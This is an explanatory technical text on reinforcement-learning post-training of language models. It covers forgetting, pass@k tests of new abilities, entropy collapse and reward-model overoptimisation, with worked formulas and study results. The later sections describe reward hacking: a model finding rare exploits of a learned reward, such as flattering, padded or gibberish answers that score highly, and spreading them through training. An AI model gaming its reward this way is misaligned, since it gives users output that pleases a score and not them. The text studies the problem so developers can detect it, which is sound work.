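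Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, prove a version of the two-hump account. Suppose the model gives the old behaviour a weight of β. Even if the model already represents both behaviours perfectly, training it to imitate only new examples adds ln(1/(1 − β)) to the loss. This term is lowest at β = 0, so training removes the old behaviour completely. The reinforcement-learning objective preserves the old behaviour, but the proof assumes that the target already includes it in the right proportion. A KL penalty builds some of the old behaviour into the target, but a reward for the new task alone does not.

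### Does reinforcement learning forget after all?

Most of the early experiments trained a model on one task. Luo and colleagues trained vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on five tasks in a row: medical questions, navigation, geometry, puzzles and financial charts. They chose recent datasets on which the models did poorly at first, to reduce the chance that pretraining had already covered them. The table gives average accuracy for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model.

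| Method | Right after learning each task | After all five tasks | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 62.8% | 40.3% | 22.5 points |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | 6.5 |
| Dr. GRPO | 55.3% | 44.7% | 10.6 |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 14.1 |

Reinforcement learning still caused less forgetting than imitation, but the model clearly lost some of what it had learned. Abilities it had before the five tasks also declined, with its average on a set of other image benchmarks falling from 59.5% to between 50.9% and 53.1% under the three unpenalised methods, and to 44.9% under imitation. This fits the simulation by Chen and colleagues in which reinforcement learning caused forgetting once the new task was far enough away.

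Luo and colleagues argue that most studies measure drift on the wrong prompts. A model can stay close to its old behaviour on today's task and change a great deal on yesterday's. For an old task, they prove that

change in expected reward ≤ B × √(H × D / 2)

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of a response in tokens, and D is the average KL divergence per token on that old task. The guarantee is weak for long responses. With rewards between 0 and 1 and 1,000 tokens, a divergence of 0.00002 nats per token allows a change of up to 0.1, and 0.002 nats allows the model to lose everything. The bound is still useful for showing which prompts matter, and a KL penalty computed on the current task doesn't cover them.

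Models can forget during training even when the tasks don't change. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, studied runs on a fixed set of problems. As the model changes in these runs, so do its responses and the problems that provide a signal. The team measured how far the current success rate on each problem had fallen below its best so far. They call the average gap the unrecovered loss.

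To isolate the effect of the changing data, one experiment trained new copies of the starting model to imitate the above-average responses saved from GRPO runs. One copy was trained on the responses in the order GRPO produced them, and the other on the same responses in shuffled order.

| Task and model | Unrecovered loss, in order | Unrecovered loss, shuffled | Final accuracy, in order | Final accuracy, shuffled |
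|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | 9.5 | 7.2 | 51.0% | 47.9% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B | 7.9 | 3.6 | 23.2% | 26.0% |
| Mathematics, Llama-3.2-3B | 7.3 | 4.4 | 21.5% | 22.2% |
| Programming, Qwen2.5-3B | 4.7 | 2.9 | 66.1% | 64.8% |
| Programming, Llama-3.2-3B | 12.4 | 4.3 | 53.2% | 57.0% |
| Programming, Qwen3-1.7B | 7.3 | 2.8 | 61.7% | 62.8% |

The original order, in which the model trained on its most recent responses, caused more forgetting in all six cases, although it also produced higher peaks and sometimes a better final score. This doesn't contradict *RL's Razor*, which compared a model's own responses with those of other models. In this experiment, every response came from the same GRPO run, and only the order differed.

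In actual GRPO runs, models could forget much of what they had learned. On mathematics, Qwen3-8B-Base's success rate on each problem rose by an average of 28.2 points from its initial value to its best, then fell by 17.5 points by the end of training. Reporting only the net gain of about 11 points would have hidden most of this movement. A KL penalty did not reliably prevent the forgetting. It pulls the model towards its starting policy, so it can't protect a skill that the starting policy never had.

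### Fresh samples or small steps?

Comparisons between imitation and reinforcement learning change many things at once, including the learning signal and often the learning rate. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) varies one factor at a time by using distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities for every token. The teacher can provide these probabilities for text written by either model, so the student gets the same kind of feedback on its own writing as on the teacher's.

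In one experiment, 1-billion-parameter Llama students learned from 8-billion-parameter teachers on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems, with two learning rates and three random seeds. At the lower rate of 0.00001, average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At 0.00005, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. The scores depended much less on whether the student or the teacher had written the training text. In a test of more learning rates on Countdown, students trained on the teacher's text forgot slightly less at nearly every rate than those trained on their own.

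The lower rate didn't necessarily reduce accuracy. With one of the two training losses, students scored between 71% and 73% on the target tasks at either rate. Fresh samples from the students themselves didn't protect against forgetting, but they helped the students solve harder versions of Countdown.

Step size probably explains part of the gap between reinforcement learning and imitation in practice, because developers usually use lower learning rates for reinforcement learning. It doesn't easily explain the gap in *RL's Razor*, which tested a range of rates for both methods with the same minimum of 0.00001. When Chen and colleagues lowered the learning rate for imitation, the model forgot less but no longer matched the accuracy of reinforcement learning, even with five times as many passes through the data. Distillation may be gentler because the teacher supplies a full set of probabilities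 at every token. Piskorz and colleagues also chose teachers from the same family as their students, which may help because text that already resembles the student's own is only mildly off-policy.

A second challenge is that models that drift equally far from the original can differ in how much general ability they keep. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, Nie (2026) deliberately damaged a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by training it at a very high learning rate to imitate solutions to school mathematics problems. Nie then trained a fresh copy of the original on the damaged model's continuations of text the copy had written. The two models ended up almost equally far from the original, at 0.01093 and 0.01092 on the paper's scale, but the damaged model kept 83% of its average score on two general tests, while the copy kept 95%. A third copy, trained with reinforcement learning,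 drifted 0.01098 and kept 99%.

This is a very small study, and its measure compares the words in the models' outputs, not their probabilities, so it provides little direct evidence about KL divergence. A test that used KL divergence also gave mixed results. *RL's Razor* would predict more forgetting with more drift, and *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that pattern on one dataset, but on a second, the models that had drifted further often forgot less. Each correlation rested on only six runs. Together with the exceptions that Chen and colleagues report, these results suggest that drift on the training prompts is a warning sign and not a measure of damage, because two models can be equally far from the start and have changed in quite different ways.

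### Why weight changes are a poor measure

Comparing a model's weights before and after training would be a convenient way to judge how far it has moved. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) did this for a range of open models and found that reinforcement learning left at least 68.5% of the parameters unchanged. This might suggest training edits a small part of the network and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour alone.

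Much of the effect comes from rounding. The models used the BF16 (bfloat16) format, which can't register a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size, or about 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02. At a learning rate of 0.000003, a typical update moves a weight by about 0.000003, so it would take roughly 26 updates in the same direction to produce a visible change.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured how many weights changed at each step of GRPO runs on five models. About 99% of the parameters had a non-zero gradient, but about 99% of the stored 16-bit weights did not change between steps. The training software also keeps a 32-bit copy of each weight, where small changes accumulate until they are large enough to change the rounded 16-bit value. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained entirely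 in 32-bit precision, performance was the same, but there were no longer any unchanged weights.

Rounding may not fully explain why so many weights stay unchanged. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu and colleagues used a comparison designed for BF16 and found that between 36% and 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, against 0.6% to 18.8% after imitation. They agree that few weights stay unchanged at a higher learning rate, but argue that rounding alone can't explain the pattern, because steady changes should add up in the 32-bit copies and eventually alter the BF16 weights. Separate runs from the same starting model also tended to change the same weights, more often than expected by chance, even with different data and algorithms. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the starting model itself steers updates towards certain parts of the network.

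Piskorz and colleagues' results favour learning rate as a simpler explanation for the contrast with imitation. In their distillation runs, 85% to 90% of weights were effectively unchanged at the lower learning rate, compared with 52% to 60% at the higher one. Training on the students' own samples never changed fewer weights than training on the teacher's text. If developers use lower learning rates for reinforcement learning, that alone will tend to leave more weights unchanged.

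Even a correct count of changed weights would not measure how much the model's behaviour has changed. In the formula for small changes, drift depends on both the size of the change and F, which differs enormously between parameters. Adding 6.9 to the logit of a token with a probability of one in a thousand raises that probability to about one half, so changing a single number produces a drift of 2.8 nats at that position. Morris and colleagues achieved much of the gain from full fine-tuning by training only 13 numbers. But large changes to parameters with little influence can leave the model's responses almost unchanged.

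In the toy task in *RL's Razor*, KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the total size of the weight changes accounted for 34%. Weighting each change by its Fisher information on the old task raised the weight-change figure to 58%. To find out how far a model has moved, developers have to compare the probabilities that the old and new versions give to actual responses to the prompts they care about.

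## Whether training can reach behaviour the model rarely shows

Policy-gradient training directly reinforces only the responses the model samples. In the 1,000-step run described earlier, each problem received about 114 rollouts, so a response with a probability of one in a million had about a 0.01% chance of appearing. The exact gradient includes that response with a weight of one in a million, but an estimate from samples nearly always omits it.

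This limit is practical. Wu, Xuan and colleagues explain in *The Invisible Leash?* (2025) that a language model gives every token some probability, so a finite response is impossible only if the sampling rules exclude it. Training can also make a response more likely without sampling it.

### How an unsampled response can become more likely

Training can make a rare behaviour more common by rewarding it on other problems where it appears more often, if the same parameters control it on both. Suppose a model checks its answer in 10% of rollouts on easy problems but in only 1 in 10,000 on hard ones, and a single parameter shifts the logit of checking equally on both. If rewards on the easy problems raise their checking rate to 90%, the odds of checking rise 81-fold on both kinds of problem. The rate on hard problems rises to about 1 in 125, so a group of eight rollouts has a 6% chance of including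 a check, up from 0.08%. Training on the hard problems can then reinforce checking directly.

Rewarding intermediate behaviour is another way to reach behaviour the model rarely shows. Suppose a program needs three features, and the model gets each one right 1% of the time, independently. All three work together in 1 rollout in a million, so a pass/fail test would almost never give a reward. If the score counts working features, each one is rewarded in about 1 rollout in 100, and training can reinforce them separately. Once each feature works 90% of the time, 73% of programs have all three.

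Penalising failures also shifts probability to other responses, but most of it goes to responses that were already common.

### Measuring new abilities with pass@k

To find out whether training adds abilities or makes existing ones more reliable, researchers compare models over many attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p, then

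pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and training raises its success rate to 90% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. Average pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50% because the trained model never solves the second problem.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines capability expansion as solving a problem that the starting model could not solve with any number of attempts. Read literally, this definition excludes almost all training, because the starting model gives every finite response some probability. In practice, a large but feasible number of attempts, k, is used to separate solutions the model can plausibly find from those it can't.

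### Starting models overtake trained ones

The best-known comparison is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion, before and after training with verifiers. They also tested models trained for programming and for problems with images.

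The trained models did better with one attempt per problem. As the number of attempts, k, reached the tens or hundreds, the starting models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. In a separate run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

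A model with enough attempts might guess the correct number, so the team read the reasoning behind rare successes. On GSM8K school word problems, the starting model and the trained model each had 25 questions that it solved less than 5% of the time. The team found at least one sound solution for 24 of the starting model's questions and 23 of the trained model's, so guessing doesn't explain the result, at least on that test.

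The choice of algorithm made little difference. PPO, GRPO, RLOO and three other methods all left pass@1 more than 40 points below the starting model's pass@256. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its starting model's pass@k at every k, presumably because the solutions contained reasoning that the smaller model would rarely have produced itself.

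### Does longer training change the result?

ProRL, a paper from NVIDIA, tests whether these runs were too short. It trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model, already distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with a form of GRPO designed to keep exploring over a long run, partly by resetting the reference policy. The paper argues that starting models catch up mainly in areas their earlier training covered well, and that long training can substantially extend reasoning elsewhere.

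Wu and colleagues, who include some of ProRL's developers, tested the released models on mathematics, science, programming, factual questions and logic puzzles, with 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per question depending on the test. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics. But it failed on 175 questions that the starting model did solve.

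The results differ by task. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96% of questions in one attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% in one attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model solved 40% and ProRL only 30%. On three other tasks, including a different graph-colouring task, ProRL still led at the largest number of attempts. These three results are the best evidence here for new abilities.

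Some of these gains and losses are due to chance. A model that solves a question once in 1,000 attempts on average will fail 1,024 times in a row about 36% of the time. Chance affects both models, though, so it doesn't easily explain why losses were 3.6 times as common as gains.

### The dispute in 2026

One study suggests that a model can learn to solve new problems even as its pass@k falls. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition problems and tracked those it had failed 256 times in a row. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of others that had been solvable became unsolvable later.

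One proposed explanation for the fall in pass@256 starts from the pass@k formula. If a model solves a problem one time in eight, its pass@256 is already almost exactly 100%. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions the model already prefers. Averaged over two benchmarks, training from the fifth to the twentieth epoch raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

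If this explanation is right, training only on problems with no successes should avoid the loss. Such training raised pass@256 above the starting model's on the harder benchmarks. Standard GRPO provides no training signal from a group in which every response fails, so the team gave each failure a reward of −1 without subtracting the group average, which pushed the model away from its common mistakes. Their full method gives most of its weight to problems with few or no successes. The table shows pass@256.

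| Test | Starting model | REINFORCE | Weighting towards unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| Minerva | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

The method mostly prevents losses. Its one large gain, on AIME, amounts to three of 30 problems.

Help from a stronger model produced larger gains. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) had a teacher write solutions to 20 problems near the limit of what the model could solve in 256 attempts. The model imitated these solutions before training with GRPO, and the team repeated the cycle three times. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. Reinforcement learning can therefore build on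 new approaches, but in this case the model first learned them from the teacher.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) is the broadest test of released models. It compares 20 trained models with their starting models on physics and mathematics. All 20 could already reason at length. Yang divides each change in pass@1 into three parts: finishing within the token limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the other model in the pair finished eight times but always got wrong. The third part contributed at most 2.1 points on any test set.

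Eight attempts is a weak test of ability, since a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all eight about 92% of the time. Yang therefore resampled or read the solutions to 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and confirmed only 3.5% as new. Where the starting model often ran out of tokens, much of the apparent improvement came from completing answers within the limit. On physics, finishing more answers accounted for the whole gain of ProRL's second version at the token limit used in its training.

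Results from other settings give more support to the idea that training can add new abilities. In the trillion-parameter training run described in *Ring-Zero* (2026), pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained search agent did better with two attempts than its starting model did with sixteen. But greater reliability alone could produce that result. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, its pass@16 is 56%, and raising the success rate to 50% gives a pass@2 of 75%. Comparing the two models at k = 1,000 would be more informative.

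Most of the gain in these mathematics experiments therefore comes from better use of abilities the model already had. Training adds few new abilities unless it focuses on unsolved problems or uses outside help. It is less clear whether this holds for agents, because their tests have used far fewer attempts.

### How few choices change

If training mostly selects among existing solutions, it might need to change only a few decisions. Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, call this sparse policy selection. They compared four trained Qwen models with their three starting models on MATH-500. At each position in the starting model's responses, they checked whether the trained model ranked a different next token highest.

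The preferred token changed at only 1% to 4% of positions, mostly where the starting model was uncertain. On average, the newly preferred token had ranked second in the starting model. According to the paper, it was always among the starting model's top five, but the paper's table lists exceptions at 0.01% to 0.12% of positions.

The team then let the starting model write but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed. Both models always chose their most likely token, so this reproduced the trained model's text and therefore its exact accuracy. The team treats the match as evidence that these few tokens cause the whole gain, but it is unsurprising given the method. A more informative test made substitutions only where the starting model's uncertainty exceeded a threshold. It matched the trained model on one pair and recovered much of the gain on the others.

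Changing a few tokens can still produce a response that the starting model would almost never write. In a 1,000-token solution, changing 2% of the tokens means changing 20. If the starting model gives each new token a probability of 25%, it will produce all 20 about once in a trillion attempts. It may still reach the same answer with a different solution, so pass@k is a better test of ability than the rank of each token.

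Akgül and colleagues also tried to get the same gains without reinforcement learning. Their method, ReasonMaxxer, samples 1,000 responses once from the starting model, on 50 problems that the model sometimes solves. Where the model is uncertain about the next token, the method makes tokens in correct responses more likely and those in incorrect responses less likely. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests and estimated training costs.

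| Starting model | Before training | Best reinforcement learning result | ReasonMaxxer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.2% | 28.7%, $200 | 28.2%, $4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.1% | 48.5%, $6,300 | 47.2%, $5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 35.3% | 43.6%, $103,000 | 44.0%, $25 |

This supports the idea that much of the gain on these tests is easy to find, though some of it may not be better reasoning. The paper reports that a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 43.6% on MATH-500 before training. Going by Yang's figures, the same model should score well over 70% with 16,000 tokens, so the paper's test probably cut many of its answers short. ReasonMaxxer also discards problems the starting model never solves, so it doesn't address the hardest part of exploration.

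### Why exploration narrows

Reinforcing common successes makes the next batch less varied. Entropy, used earlier for the information in a pass/fail verdict, also measures this variety. For a choice among any number of options, it is

H = −(the sum, over all options, of p × ln p)

Entropy is zero when the model is certain. In the earlier example with two correct responses, exact-gradient training raised the probability of one from 20% to 92.5% and lowered the other from 10% to 6.5%, which reduced entropy from 0.80 to 0.30 nats. The rarer response always earned full reward, yet its chance of appearing in a group of eight fell from 57% to 42%.

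Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, derive a general rule for small updates. The change in entropy is roughly proportional to

−advantage × (log probability of the response − a baseline set by the alternatives)

Entropy fell in the team's runs because the model was consistently more confident in its correct responses than in its incorrect ones. Rewarding a response that is already likely lowers entropy, and penalising it raises entropy. GRPO's advantages average zero within a group, so the two effects might have cancelled without this difference in confidence.

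Earlier research found that accuracy tends to rise as entropy falls, but Li and colleagues argue that training can improve accuracy without this loss of entropy. Their method, Entrocraft, sets a target range for entropy. It drops above-average responses from the update when entropy is too low and below-average ones when it is too high. The best schedule lowered the target steadily during training, while training with a fixed target eventually became unstable. The table shows average accuracy after different numbers of training samples, in experiments that mainly used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

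| Test and method | 100,000 | 200,000 | 300,000 | 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, GRPO | 75.2% | 75.4% | 75.6% | 76.6% |
| MATH-500, Entrocraft | 76.9% | 78.9% | 79.3% | 79.9% |
| AIME 2025, GRPO | 9.9% | 10.1% | 9.6% | 9.4% |
| AIME 2025, Entrocraft | 13.1% | 14.2% | 14.8% | 16.2% |

Entropy control helped this model keep improving, but more varied output alone doesn't restore lost abilities. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the starting model's, it still solved fewer problems than the starting model over many attempts. Random variation spreads probability over many continuations, few of which lead towards a solution.

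### Starting from part of a solution

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) studied problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had failed in all 128 attempts. Rewarding entropy made the model's output increasingly random without making more of these problems solvable. Adding easier problems hindered training on the hard ones, because the model improved on the easier problems and stalled on the rest.

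Privileged on-policy exploration (POPE) gives the model the beginning of a human-written solution for it to continue. It uses the shortest opening that leads to at least one success, so training has something to reinforce. Half of the hard prompts include this opening. The model trains only on what it writes itself, not on the human text.

Training with the opening supplied could also help the model solve the original problem without it. Suppose the model finds the right opening once in 10,000 attempts and completes it correctly 1% of the time, so it succeeds once in a million attempts. If the training raises the completion rate to 90%, the model succeeds about once in 11,000 attempts, even if it is no better at finding the opening.

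Qu and colleagues think real transfer is stronger because reasoning models often go back over earlier steps, so a model working from a supplied opening also practises from points it could reach alone. When they told the model not to restate or revisit the supplied text, it did better with the opening but worse without it, as this explanation predicts.

The table shows the results without help on the hard training problems and on HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition that wasn't in the training data.

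| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | HMMT, pass@1 | HMMT, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% | 53.0% |
| Imitating full solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 24.5% | 48.1% |
| Hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% | 63.8% |
| Hard problems with POPE | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% | 67.5% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy problems | 2.2% | 25.1% | 37.0% | 60.1% |
| The same mixture with POPE | 14.0% | 36.4% | 40.5% | 70.4% |

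Ordinary training on the hard problems made progress partly because the starting model's success rate on them was slightly above zero. POPE helped most when the training set also included easy problems, as it does in most large training runs. The method needs a written solution for each hard problem, and Qu and colleagues don't expect it to be enough when a model lacks the necessary knowledge altogether.

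### Rare exploits under a learned reward

The same limit can delay the discovery of flaws in a reward model. If a kind of response earns an undeservedly high score but appears only once in a million rollouts, a run with 2,048 rollouts per step has an 18% chance of producing it in the first 100 steps and an 87% chance within 1,000. A run can therefore look sound for hundreds of steps because no rollout has yet exposed the flaw.

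The exploit can spread quickly once the model finds it. Qu and colleagues saw this pattern with a legitimate solution. When they trained on a single hard problem, the reward often stayed at zero until one chance success, and then the model learned the solution quickly. An undeserved reward would have the same effect, since the update depends only on the score.

A rare exploit spreads faster as it becomes more common. Suppose one logit controls how often the model uses an exploit that adds 1 to the reward, and training follows the exact gradient with a step size of one. Each update then raises the logit by p(1 − p), where p is the exploit's current frequency. Going from 0.1% to 1% takes about 900 updates, from 1% to 10% about 95, and from 10% to 50% about 13. With sampled rollouts, the early phase is less predictable because a few lucky samples can shorten it considerably.

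Reward models may also make exploits easier to reach than correct solutions to hard problems. A verifier usually gives no reward for a nearly correct answer, whereas a reward model might score an answer slightly higher for being slightly longer or more flattering. Training can then move in small, rewarded steps towards extremely long or flattering answers, even if the starting model would never have produced them. Shared parameters can spread the habit to other prompts, and methods that broaden exploration may find such exploits sooner.

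Developers can look for flaws in a learned reward before training by sampling many responses from the starting model and reading those with the highest scores. This can reveal an exploit that appears once in 1,000 responses, but it will probably miss one that appears once in a million or only after training has changed the model.

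## What happens to true quality as a learned reward is optimised

Training can go wrong under a learned reward even if the model never finds a rare exploit. Any score with errors overestimates, on average, the quality of the responses it selects, because a response can score highly through real quality or through a lucky error. As optimisation continues, the learned reward usually keeps rising, while true quality rises more slowly, levels off and often falls. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

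In *Lecture 9* of a course on post-training, Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An overoptimised model gets high scores from the reward model even on new prompts, but those scores no longer track what users want. Testing on held-out prompts with the same reward model therefore doesn't reveal the problem.

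### Selecting on a noisy score

Suppose the true quality of a model's responses to a prompt follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the reward model adds an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0. The average quality of responses with score s is then

s × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the two variances are equal, responses that score 3 have an average quality of 1.5, and the other 1.5 is error. The second and third columns of the table show what happens when we sample several responses and keep the highest-scoring one.

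| Responses sampled | Score of the best | Its true quality | Score, with rare gibberish | True quality, with rare gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 2.25 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 4.16 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 8.01 | −1.05 |

True quality rises by half as much as the score. A noisier reward model would make this gain smaller but not reverse it, because the fraction in the formula is always positive. Even if the errors had nine times the variance of quality, true quality would rise by a tenth of each increase in the score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove this formula for normal errors and show that it holds approximately for small, bounded ones. They conclude that when true quality falls, either the errors break these assumptions or some other process is involved.

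True quality can fall if the reward model's largest errors occur at the highest scores. In the last two columns, one response in 1,000 is gibberish with a true quality of −3, but the reward model scores it 10. The gibberish almost never appears in ten samples but appears in a thousand samples 63% of the time. Whenever it appears, it is selected because it has the highest score.

Real reward models can fail in the same way more gradually. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to reward length and keep doing so well after extra words stop helping. Length may also correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be long, and then padding raises the score without adding information. Gao and colleagues expect failures outside the range of the training data to cause most of the decline in true reward.

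### The founding experiment

Gao and colleagues needed far more ratings to measure the decline than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a large reward model instead. This "gold" model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, and its score counted as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. The team trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation.

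They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either PPO without a KL penalty or best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold reward rose and later fell while the proxy reward kept rising. Larger proxies led to higher peaks and gentler declines.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Going through 2,000 comparisons four times did not improve the gold reward at all, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

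Policy size mattered less than the team expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the smaller policy and gained less from optimisation, but two results were almost the same for both: the KL divergence at which gold reward peaked, and the gap between proxy and gold scores.

### The KL divergence of best-of-n

Best-of-n changes no parameters, but it does change the distribution of responses, so it has a KL divergence from the starting policy. Let u be the share of the starting policy's responses that score no higher than a given response. For an ordinary sample, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples, values near 1 are more likely, and the probability density is n × uⁿ⁻¹. The log ratio of the two densities is ln n + (n − 1) ln u, and the average of ln u for the selected response is −1/n. The divergence is therefore

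KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The divergence is 0.64 nats for the best of four samples, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10.0 for the best of 60,000. Multiplying the number of samples by ten adds only about 2.3 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. However large n is, selection can do no more than return the better answer every time, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula assumes that the samples are all different. It is accurate for long texts, provided that n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1.

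Beirami and colleagues also show that the selected response scores higher than a fresh sample at most n/(n + 1) of the time. The best of four responses can therefore beat a fresh sample up to 80% of the time, with a divergence of no more than 0.64 nats.

### Two curves for true reward

Gao and colleagues found simple formulas for the gold reward in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

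Reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β ln d)

Best-of-n: R = d × (α − β d)

Roughly, α describes how quickly true reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. Both are fitted constants that depend on the method, the reward model and its data. This β is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty.

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the slope of the reinforcement learning curve, α − β − β ln d, is zero when ln d = 1. The curve therefore peaks at d = e, or a KL divergence of e² ≈ 7.4 nats. The reward returns to zero when ln d = 2, or a KL divergence of e⁴ ≈ 55 nats.

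| KL divergence | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 1 | 1.00 |
| 7.4 nats | 2.72 | 1.36 |
| 20 nats | 4.47 | 1.12 |
| 55 nats | 7.39 | 0 |
| 100 nats | 10 | −1.51 |

The first nat brought almost three quarters of the maximum gain in true quality. At 55 nats, the model is no better than before training, even though its proxy reward may be higher than ever.

The location of the peak is very sensitive to β. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises the maximum reward from 1.36 to 1.79. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, α was nearly the same for proxy reward models of all sizes, while β fell smoothly as model size increased. A larger reward model therefore mainly delayed the decline and made it more gradual.

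Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the results well when they tested it up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less well supported. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, which can't be right, but they kept it because the alternatives fit or extrapolated worse. Both formulas are fits to results from one setting and aren't derived from a theory.

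### Why KL divergence can't compare optimisers

PPO needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, about ten times as much by Lambert's reading of the plots. Its gold reward also began to decline at a higher divergence. At a given divergence, PPO can therefore look both less effective and safer than best-of-n.

Best-of-n samples responses from the starting policy and selects among them only by score. PPO's updates accumulate, and some of the resulting changes to the policy are unrelated to reward. Suppose the starting policy opens 5% of its responses with "Sure", and training happens to raise this to 100%. That alone adds ln 20, or about 3 nats, to the KL divergence from the starting policy without making the responses any better or worse. In these runs, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

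PPO's extra divergence comes from how it searches for a policy, not from reinforcement learning's objective. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, in an idealised limit, best-of-n gives the same result as the best policy under a KL constraint.

Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is useful for tracking one method but not for comparing two. Harmless changes can produce a large divergence, and a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter behaviour.

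A plot of gold reward against proxy reward compares PPO and best-of-n more fairly, because both methods optimise the proxy. Their curves look much more alike on that plot. PPO starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward, so it needs a bigger increase in proxy reward to match best-of-n's gold reward, but it then reaches a higher gold reward at its peak. Its large KL divergence therefore didn't mean that it exploited the reward model more.

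### What a gold model leaves out

The experiment measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold model, not the gap between the proxy and people's judgements. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt was a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of ten answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 30,000 was a rambling sentence about potholes, but the gold model gave it 0.55, so the experiment counts it as an improvement.

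The gold and proxy models also came from the same GPT-3 family, so they may have shared mistakes that the experiment couldn't detect. Lambert describes a check by Anthropic that uses human data directly. The company split its human comparisons in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter preference model on each half, optimised a policy against one of the models and scored it with both. If the two scores diverge, the policy is exploiting quirks of the model it was optimised against. A bias in the people who made the comparisons would affect both halves, so this check would miss it.

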